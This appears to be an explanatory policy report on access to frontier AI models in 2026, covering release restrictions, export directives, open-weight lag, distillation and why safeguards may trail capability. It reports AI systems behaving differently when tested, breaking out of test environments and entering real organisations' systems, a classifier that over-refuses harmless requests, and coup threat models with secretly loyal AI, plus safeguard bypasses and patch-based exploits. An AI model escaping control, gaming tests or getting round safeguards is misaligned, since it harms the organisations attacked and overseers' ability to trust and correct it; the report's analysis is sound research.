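A government that sees a model as a military or intelligence asset may want to use it first, or to stop others from using it. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it directs agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". A developer can serve the army and the public at the same time, so this doesn't take the models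 away from other users, as exclusive government use would.

Strategic value and danger are hard to tell apart, since the ability to break into foreign networks makes a model both useful to a government and dangerous in the wrong hands. How officials choose between users can help show which concern is driving them. Officials who fear misuse should care about who is trustworthy, since an American criminal is no safer than a foreign one, while those who want an advantage over other states should care about nationality and alliances.

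Laws can limit what a government may demand. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the Trump administration could not lawfully have required licenses for AI models without relying on an existing statute or getting Congress to pass a new one. Denying a model to other countries also achieves little if they can get an equally good one elsewhere, and the developer loses customers.

### Scarce computing power and in-house models

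A developer pays for training once, but needs chips every time someone uses the model. When demand exceeds the supply of chips, the developer can raise the price, ration use or delay the release. OpenAI told Fortune that a limited first release of GPT-6 Astra would also give it time to add capacity, because Astra is "a very large model". It planned to offer an especially fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol to only some customers at first, for the same reason. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5 in July, subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, and needed credits after that. Anthropic did not give a reason, but a shortage of computing power would explain these limits.

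Safeguards make the shortage worse because chips used to monitor a model cannot serve customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company monitors Astra for unauthorised actions whenever a customer's version uses tools, at "significant compute cost".

Developers also need chips for their own research. A developer that cares only about money should keep a model in-house when an hour of chip time is worth more to its own researchers than it earns from customers. If AI starts to do a large share of AI research, the value of that hour to researchers could rise steeply, because each improvement helps to produce the next. This would make it more attractive to keep models secret and in-house. But customers would also pay more for such a model, and a developer in debt may need their money now, so some developers might still sell access.

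Insiders already have some head start. OpenAI's staff can use a model of Astra's class before its public release, once it has passed alignment tests. On 28 August, six days before Astra's launch, the company restarted a large training run that it had paused while tightening the rules for work on future versions, so it was working on Astra's successors before customers had Astra. Outsiders can see prices and waiting lists, but a developer can keep an in-house model secret, so public evidence may make access look better than it is.

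### The restrictions of 2026

In early April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't sell it to the public. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the programme that gave selected organisations access. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic admitted over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free credits for participants, who then paid $25 per million tokens (word fragments) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote.

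On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. Each had to meet security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. This selection is consistent with danger being the main reason for limiting access, because Anthropic chose the organisations with the most to protect, and many were foreign.

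OpenAI opened its own vetted programme more widely. *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders* (VPNCentral) reports that individuals could verify themselves on a website, while companies applied through OpenAI's representatives. Those in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 14 April for tasks such as analysing malicious software. The participants named in *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* (VPNCentral) include seven large banks and investment firms, as well as security and technology companies. OpenAI also uses classifiers to check GPT-5.6's answers for signs of misuse in cybersecurity and biology. In higher-risk cases, a larger model reviews the conversation before the user can see the answer.

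The US government then took a role in deciding who gets models and when. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers models whose cyber abilities pass a threshold that the director of the National Security Agency determines through a classified process. Under the framework, developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "other trusted partners", and could choose those partners with the government.

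The order gives access to the government first, trusted partners next and everyone else last. It is often summarized as 30 days before public release, which understates the possible delay because the order sets no limit on the wait between the second group and the third. The UK's Take-Off scenario has a similar queue, with the public around six months behind. If task lengths double every 3.6 months, the lag formula puts a 30-day head start at a factor of only 1.2 in task length, compared with 3.2 for six months. The order aims both to protect critical infrastructure and to preserve American dominance in AI, so its purpose reflects both the models' danger and their strategic value.

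Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and received an export control directive three days later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

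The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the flaws, and every model tested could write the demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order removed a model over something anyone could already do with models that stayed on sale.

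The stated concern was danger, yet the order divided users by nationality, which suggests a concern with strategic value. This isn't conclusive, because export control law deals with foreigners anyway and may have been the quickest tool. Mythos 5 returned in a similar pattern, with the government approving access for a set of US organisations on 26 June while Anthropic was still negotiating over its other partners at home and abroad. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access to both models on 1 July. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often.

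Meanwhile, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, according to *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026). This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI began with around 20 companies on 26 June, according to *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026), and released the model broadly on 9 July. OpenAI's own rules had not required such a small group, because GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical threshold. The company said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from many people who need them, including cyber defenders and foreign partners. Here too, the government's view of the danger limited access, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to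 object.

All of this happened before the voluntary framework was due in August. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals an "almost vibes-based system". The order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. But a developer that had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best models had good reason to agree when officials asked for a smaller release.

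Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. The framework was still secret in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s … Licensing System*, says this leaves several questions open, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the June restrictions were improvised exceptions or early examples of a lasting system.

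OpenAI's next major release, GPT-6 Astra, reached the public quickly even though it was the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release by several weeks to strengthen safeguards. On 3 September it released Astra to a limited set of customers, and planned to add all paying subscribers and developers within days. The general version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, which OpenAI allowed only for testers at first and then for approved defenders.

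Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale without such a staged start. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that it became available on 17 November to subscribers on several paid plans, and to developers at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. That is less than a third of Mythos Preview's price in April.

| Model | Who could use it at first | Wait for general access |
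|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | About two months, until Fable 5 offered a similar model with safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 | The public for three days, then nobody | 19 days, until its return |
| GPT-5.6 | Around 20 companies | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of customers | Days, according to OpenAI's plan |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Paying subscribers and developers | None |

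These waits shrank during 2026, although they should have grown if higher capability by itself reduced access. But the table leaves out delays before a model's launch, which is when any government review under the secret framework would take place. It also counts a model as generally available even when its strongest cyber abilities are not. Those abilities were still restricted because they were dangerous, but better safeguards allowed the rest of the model to reach the public. Five launches by two companies are too few to establish a trend, and one government order could make the waits longer again.

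### Dependence on access that others can revoke

Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and everyone else, to varying degrees, "dependent states". The June directive showed dependent states how little control they had when businesses and government users in allied countries lost Anthropic's best models without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to such models is becoming part of national cyber defence. A country that uses an American model to find flaws in its power grid could lose that help during a quarrel with Washington, when it might need the help most.

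They do not think the danger is acute yet. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as default passwords or outdated software, which a country can fix without a frontier model. June's disruption was also limited, because Anthropic's older models kept working and its customers lost only the newest tools, for less than three weeks. The exposure grows if the gap between the newest model and the next best becomes important for defence.

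A country could try to build its own frontier model, but it would have to keep up with costs that at least double every year. Woodward and Rogoyski consider this unrealistic for most states. They recommend a more modest kind of sovereignty, in which a country runs models on computers it controls, decides how to deploy them and governs its own data. They would combine this with shared regional projects, investment in skilled people, ordinary cybersecurity and agreements that guarantee access.

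Each measure protects against a different failure. A company's guarantee would not have helped in June, because the US government overrode the company, so the guarantee would have to come from the government itself. Running a model domestically protects against such an order only if the country already has the weights. Open-weight models are therefore a natural backup, though they are less capable than the best closed ones, and relying on the leading Chinese ones creates its own political risks.

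The secret US framework could also limit other governments' ability to judge the risk themselves. Anthropic let the UK government's AI Security Institute test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. If the framework forbids sharing unreleased models with foreign governments, Britain could lose that early access and have to rely on American assessments.

### Whether restriction creates a danger of its own

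Keeping a dangerous model from the public also leaves a few people with abilities that nobody else has. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes how some risks call for more control over AI and others for wider distribution, so a measure against one can make another worse.

A government that wants to persecute its opponents normally needs many officials to help, and some of them may leak, blow the whistle or resign. Barak worries about AI systems that would do none of these things. Legislatures and courts have also been slower than the executive to adapt to AI, so they may be unable to stop an abuse in time. That gap would grow if only the executive had the best models.

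*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, makes a related argument. It identifies exclusive access to powerful abilities as one of three ways AI could help a small group seize power, along with AI workers loyal to one leader and AI systems with secret loyalties. Exclusive access is a danger even if the AI works as intended, because the people in charge of it may be the problem, and better alignment alone would not help with that.

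One proposed defence against a power grab is to give AI systems a good character, so that they refuse to take part. Barak supports this but does not want to rely on it. An AI system in a classified setting may know too little about the outside world to recognise a plot, and Barak would not want it to decide for itself when to leak secrets. Barak therefore wants to strengthen oversight by giving legislators, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens powerful models of their own.

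The main reply is that broad access to dangerous abilities may be impossible to undo. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. If someone then discovered that the model helps with biological weapons, it would be too late to withdraw it. A monopoly on a model, by contrast, can end when its owner releases it or a rival catches up. On this view, it is safer to start with too little access than with too much.

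This reply is strongest for open weights. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, as Anthropic did within hours in June. Withdrawal stops further use, but it cannot take back an attack plan that someone has already obtained. A monopoly also may not be temporary, because a group that has used its head start to take power may be able to prevent others from ever catching up. Both mistakes can therefore be permanent.

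How much to restrict access also depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Barak expects it to favour defenders in cybersecurity, since it can make secure software cheaper and give a small hospital the equivalent of a full-time security team. That supports wider access. Barak is less sure about biological weapons, where restricting what models will answer can give society time to build up vaccines, early detection and screening of DNA orders. Barak does not expect those restrictions to work forever, because open models keep improving.

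Barak's preferred compromise is to restrict specific abilities when there is a measurable risk, and otherwise keep models widely available. The releases of Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra come close to this. A journalist who wants to search a million government documents needs a model that is good at reading, not one that can break into a protected server.

Even narrow restrictions require someone to choose the exceptions. Most of the early users that Anthropic and OpenAI have named are technology companies and banks, and none is a court, legislature or newspaper. Executive Order 14409 gives the executive branch a role in selecting trusted partners. In *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (June 2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors". If officials also chose who could use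 the strongest general models, a newspaper investigating the government would need the government's approval to use them.

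## How capabilities spread after the leading models have them

Restricting one model limits access to an ability only until someone else offers it, which usually takes months. Better algorithms and chips make the ability cheaper to reproduce, other developers train on the leading model's answers, and eventually someone publishes weights that anyone can download. Annex B's link between higher capability and lower access describes the frontier at one moment, whereas a particular ability tends to start scarce and become common over time.

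### Falling prices

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites two estimates from 2025 of how fast the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls. Stanford's AI Index found that the price of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or roughly 19-fold per year. Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year depending on the task and the standard required, and about 40-fold per year for mid-range benchmarks.

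More recent figures vary just as much. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares what pairs of models cost to run on hacking tasks that both models always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released four months later, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months after it, cost $0.28. The cost fell 2.5-fold in the first pair and 45-fold in the second, over about the same time. These figures use different companies' advertised prices, so they reflect profit margins as well as efficiency.

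More developers can build a model with a given capability as training gets cheaper, whereas lower running costs mainly add users. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard set of photographs cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 3.8-fold a year. AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for this task about every nine months. Together, these improvements would cut the cost about 3.6-fold a year (2^(1/2) × 2^(12/9)), which explains nearly all of the fall. The rate for today's language models could be quite different.

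### Why the biggest spenders still get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown turn this into a simple model. A developer invests *i* dollars in training. A function *f*ₕ converts the money into computing operations, and a second function *f*ₐ converts the operations into performance *p*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Better chips raise *f*ₕ and better algorithms raise *f*ₐ. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance (the performance effect), so the developer with the largest budget can reach levels that nobody has reached yet.

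An example with invented budgets shows both effects. Suppose training a model that can break into well-protected networks would cost $2 billion with today's methods and chips, and this cost falls by three quarters every year. Three developers each keep their budget constant.

| Developer | Training budget | Gets the ability after |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company | $1 billion | 6 months |
| Mid-sized company | $50 million | 2 years 8 months |
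| University group | $2 million | 5 years |

By the time the university group gains the old ability, everyone has it, and the leader's unchanged $1 billion buys as much as $1 trillion would today. The leader's proportional lead in effective computing power is the same as at the start.

If costs fall by a factor *g* each year, a follower trails the leader by

*L* = ln(leader's budget / follower's budget) / ln(*g*) years

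The lag in the formula does not depend on the cost of the ability, so the mid-sized company is about two years and two months behind on everything, from writing poetry to attacking power grids.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will usually be the first to encounter a dangerous capability and that others will follow. But a specialised model may need far less computing power than a general one. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the computation of GPT-3, a language model from the same year, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. A small group might therefore get such a capability first. A leading developer can also fail to notice what its model can do, and the public may find out only after the release.

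The leader's advantage shrinks if performance hits a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now barely improves them. But where people compete directly, as in share trading or a lawsuit, even a slightly better model can be worth a lot. Hacking probably includes both kinds of task. An old model is good enough to attack a neglected server, but breaking into a well-defended network may require a better model than the one its defenders use.

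The example assumes constant budgets, equal access to new methods, and developers who can use only the models they train. In practice, leading companies have increased their spending faster than others. If the leading company in the example doubled its budget every year while the others kept theirs constant, the others would fall another half a year behind each year. Leading companies also keep their best algorithms secret, which slows followers down further.

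Even so, real followers catch up faster than the formula predicts. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150 on an index that combines many benchmarks, and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, a score of 148. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computation to train. If training costs fell fourfold a year, a follower with an eleventh of the budget would need about 21 months to catch up, but Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 in under six months. The estimate of GPT-5's training computation is speculative, but it would have to be far too high to explain the difference. Either followers are benefiting from something besides the general fall in costs, or their test scores overstate their ability.

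### Copying a leader's answers

One such gain comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The follower sends the leading model a large number of prompts *x* and collects its answers *y*. It then adjusts its own model's weights θ to make those answers as probable as possible, by maximising

Σ log *q*(*y* | *x*; θ)

where *q* is the probability that the follower's model gives to the leader's answer. The leader may have spent a great deal of computing power on trial and error before its model found a good way to solve a problem. The follower only has to pay for the solution.

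A follower that distills a leader's model still needs a capable model to start from, and it can copy only what appears in the answers. If the leader hides its model's reasoning, the follower sees the result without most of the steps. Distillation alone is also unlikely to make the follower's model better than the leader's.

Selling a closed model widely can speed up the development of open models, because any customer could copy it. A staged release to 50 trusted organisations delays copying as well as use. Gomes lists some defences for models already on sale, such as hidden marks in the output that show where it came from and legal liability for copying. These help a developer prove the copying, but by then the copier already has its own model.

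Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the open models' progress comes from distillation, because developers rarely disclose all of their training data.

### How far behind open models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By this measure, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out.

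The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading models. A government department barred from using Chinese models therefore faces a lag of about six months instead of three.

Epoch estimates that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model's lead is statistically significant. If the open model must score higher, the average lag is six months.

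The estimated gap depends even more on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Epoch suggests that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to the public tests. If so, the private tests are a better guide to the performance a user would get.

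Some evidence from ordinary work supports this. Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). No model reliably met Epoch's standards. The best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks such as coding, while open models struggled even with those.

In cybersecurity, AISI found in July that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short tests of a single skill and by almost seven on simulated attacks against a whole network. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gave a similar figure in October for a newer model, GLM-5.3. It scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores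 come from only a few tests.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 with a stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
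| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Transformation Economy | The British scenario's assumption for 2030 | About 18 months |

All of the measured lags could be too short, because they leave out any time during which a developer had the same ability in-house.

Still, the 18-month lead in Transformation Economy is about twice the longest measured lag and six times the shortest. A lead that long is conceivable. If costs fell fourfold a year and followers could not copy, a leader would need only eight times a follower's budget to stay 18 months ahead, and in that scenario only two companies can pay for the largest training runs. But something would have to stop the shortcuts that followers use now. For instance, the two leaders might keep their best models in-house, or Moonshot and its Chinese competitors might stop publishing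 weights. Transformation Economy would be more useful if it specified what stops them.

### Does slower progress help open models catch up?

Annex B suggests that open models may catch up when the leaders slow down. In the model by Pilz and colleagues, that depends on why the leaders slow down. If they stop increasing their budgets, the followers' lag stops growing. If they hit a ceiling, the lag shrinks towards zero. But if progress slows because nobody finds better algorithms or chips, followers have to wait longer for costs to fall. With a twentyfold difference in budgets, the lag is about 2.2 years when costs fall fourfold a year and 4.3 years when they halve each year.

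Slow Burn, the British scenario in which open models narrow the gap after a slowdown, mixes these causes. Limits on computing power would hurt the biggest spenders most and help open models, while limits on model design would hold everyone back and could lengthen the lag.

The past three years do not support a simple rule either. Even as AI progress sped up, the lag AISI measured in open models' cyber capabilities narrowed from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, finds that open models took more than a year after launch to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, in July 2024, but about seven months to match GPT-4o, in December 2024.

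Other measures moved the opposite way. Epoch put the average lag at three months for 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. But Raschka puts R1 130 days behind, further than Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 (71 days) or Kimi K3 in 2026 (95 days). Fast progress doesn't prevent open models from keeping up, but the gap hasn't steadily closed.

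One forecaster did rely on such a trend. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, measured how long open models took to catch up and forecast in *Prediction* that one would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind.

### The time defenders have

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a leading model first has an ability and when that ability is widely available. People who might be harmed by misuse can prepare for it during this time. AISI similarly describes the lag of open models as giving defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare.

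In hacking, open-weight models have recently lagged the leading models by about five months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's model, whose weights were released in November, with Anthropic's restricted model, which launched in June. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi took over a small simulated company network in three out of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so nobody had to remove its safeguards first. The networks had no human defenders, and neither model took over AISI's hardest network.

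Only a few months earlier, an open model was much weaker. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July assessment in which Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

Defenders can use the buffer to search their software for flaws with a leading model, fix what they find, replace systems that nobody can fix, and get better at spotting intruders. But they may not be able to use all of that time. Suppose an open model will match a closed model's new ability in five months. A hospital might wait two months for access to the closed model and need another two to test and install updates without disrupting its equipment, which leaves one month to find the flaws.

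Fixing a flaw can also show attackers where it is. Firefox's developers publish changes to the browser's code before most users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, which turned them into working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. In one of these attacks, a user only had to visit a website for the attacker to steal files from their computer. The more flaws defenders fix during the buffer, the more such clues they publish, so they also have to deliver updates faster.

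The buffer may help less in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. Five months is also a short time to develop and distribute a vaccine, though it is reasonable for updating a browser.

### Whether to restrict open weights

A government could try to lengthen the buffer by restricting open models. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that this may make the danger harder to see without reducing it. Only 39 countries host large public cloud centres, and only 30 of those have the chips that AI needs. For most others, adapting somebody else's open model is the only realistic way to get their own. If they lose that option and get nothing in return, some users will turn to foreign providers, smuggled chips and unofficial copies, where regulators see less.

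Gomes supports this with evidence about other kinds of restriction. In 2025, American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of AI chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or knew that staff were using AI tools their organisation had banned. Both cases show that people evade bans, but not that bans fail to reduce total use. Employees who use a forbidden chatbot to write emails are also a poor guide to what criminals would do.

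Gomes also argues that closed models are not as safe as their supporters think. Researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by training it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service, for less than $0.20. This is a fair point about any company that lets customers retrain its models. But OpenAI can inspect the training examples and close the account, which the publisher of an open model cannot do.

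As an alternative, Gomes would build controls into the chips. The controls could record large training runs and limit what unregistered users can do, and an international body similar to the nuclear inspectorate would oversee the system. Chips that people already own would not have these controls. This gap is serious because Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in 2025 that models that run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year.

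Supporters of openness also point to its value in defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of such releases, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital can't change its defences in a week the way a ransomware gang can change its tactics.

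The argument about hacking can now be tested. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits a claim from earlier that autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Claude Mythos with open weights in April. The main evidence was that GLM-5.3, which Lambert considered about as capable, had been available for over a month without much visible harm. "Black October", a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, followed. Lambert largely stands by the claim but is nervous about it, and now thinks "fine" may understate the cost and disruption.

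GLM-5.3 was probably not a full test. It scored five points below Claude Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index, and the open model that AISI found comparable to Mythos 5 appeared on 4 November, five days after Lambert's article. Much of any damage would also come later, because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

The best reply to both Gomes and Lambert is that months of calm after one release are weak evidence about the next, more capable model, and nobody could recall that model either. An imperfect restriction can still be useful, because a few more months of preparation may save lives.

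But a single country would struggle to gain those months. If the United States had banned the release of capable open models before December, Amazon could not have published Ergo, but Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been available to anyone, and the lag would still have been three months. The lag would have been longer only if Chinese developers had held back their open models too. The American framework for reviewing new models reportedly doesn't cover open ones yet, so a closed model may face a review that an equally capable open model avoids a few months later.

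## Why safety measures and laws may fall behind faster progress

A few months' warning before a dangerous ability spreads helps only if researchers, companies and governments can act that quickly. The Government Office for Science doubts they can, so Annex B pairs higher capability with lower security.

### The argument and its premises

Researchers and legislators mostly respond to AI systems that already exist. After a model first gains a new ability, it takes time to put a working safeguard or an enforceable law in place to cover it. The leading models keep improving in the meantime. For a given delay, the faster they improve, the further ahead they are when the safeguard or law takes effect.

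The lag formula gives the gap as 2^(*R*/*d*), so the gap depends only on the ratio of *R* to the doubling time *d*. METR's doubling time has fallen from 196 days to about 110, so a safeguard that once took a year to develop would now have to take less than seven months to leave the same gap. If safety work sped up by less than that, it would still fall further behind.

The argument needs four premises:

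1. People respond to a new ability only after it has appeared.
2. Their response time shrinks less than the doubling time does.
3. Safeguards and laws made for older models don't work well for newer ones.
4. Developers build and release the next model without waiting for the response.

If any of these is false, faster progress need not leave safety further behind. For example, a law that covers every future model still applies when a new model comes out, and if a developer holds back each model until its safeguards are ready, safeguards don't lag behind in the models it sells.

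*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, defends the premise about response times with a thought experiment in which the technological change of 1925 to 2025 takes ten years, while people still think, sleep and hold meetings at their usual speed. The first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the crisis, believed that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". The thought experiment assumes that all technology accelerates tenfold, which has not happened, and that institutions cannot speed up, though some can in an emergency.

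Response time also depends partly on funding. The Government Office for Science cites a 2024 estimate that investment in AI capabilities may be over 100 times investment in alignment research. More funding could shorten the lag even if AI develops at the same pace.

A wider gap between AI progress and safeguards does not necessarily mean more harm. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped to write, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge that general-purpose AI is becoming more reliable, secure and trustworthy overall. Yet Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, still called the gap between technological progress and effective safeguards "a critical challenge" (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*). Annex B's lower security score follows only if new dangers grow faster than protection improves.

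### Why tests wear out

A safety test can distinguish between models only while some of them fail it. Once most models score near the top, the test is "saturated" and someone has to build a harder one, which takes longer as AI improves. METR, for example, has to time people on every new task. If three people each try ten tasks, half-hour tasks take 15 hours of paid work and week-long tasks take 1,200.

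Benchmark scores may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. In an experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, tuning language models to sound warm made errors such as unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more likely but hardly changed the models' benchmark scores. Models have also become better at recognising tests, and some behave differently in them, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release.

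Developers have little time to look for such problems. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra only ten or eleven weeks apart. But tests of long tasks are slow, and some failures are rare. If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, the number of runs that gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

A failure that occurs once in a thousand runs therefore takes about 3,000 runs to find. At 20 hours each, that is 60,000 hours of testing. A developer can do many runs at once, but it has to start again whenever it changes the model to fix something.

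Competition makes this worse. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious rival. The time pressure therefore comes from when companies choose to release their systems, as well as from how fast the technology advances.

### When people cannot check the work

Developers train models partly by asking people which of two answers is better and making the preferred kind of answer more likely. This works as long as people can tell which answer is better. If they can't find the flaw in a long mathematical proof or a large program, they may reward an answer that merely looks right.

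More reviewers can make up for weaker judgement, up to a point. If each of *n* reviewers (an odd number) independently picks the better answer with probability *q*, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *q*^*k* (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over all *k* greater than *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* reviewers out of *n*. It takes about 40 reviewers who are each right 60% of the time to match one who is right 90% of the time. If *q* falls below 50%, perhaps because the wrong answers are more persuasive, extra reviewers make the verdict worse.

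Slow progress would not prevent this problem, which depends on the level of capability, but it would give researchers more time to find methods that rely less on human judgement. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* argues that existing safety techniques are brittle and often fail on new, more capable systems. Anthropic and AISI both reported in 2026 that monitoring also gets harder as models advance.

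### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026, two leading developers found that their models had attacked real organisations during safety tests. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. A longer analysis from September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth case.

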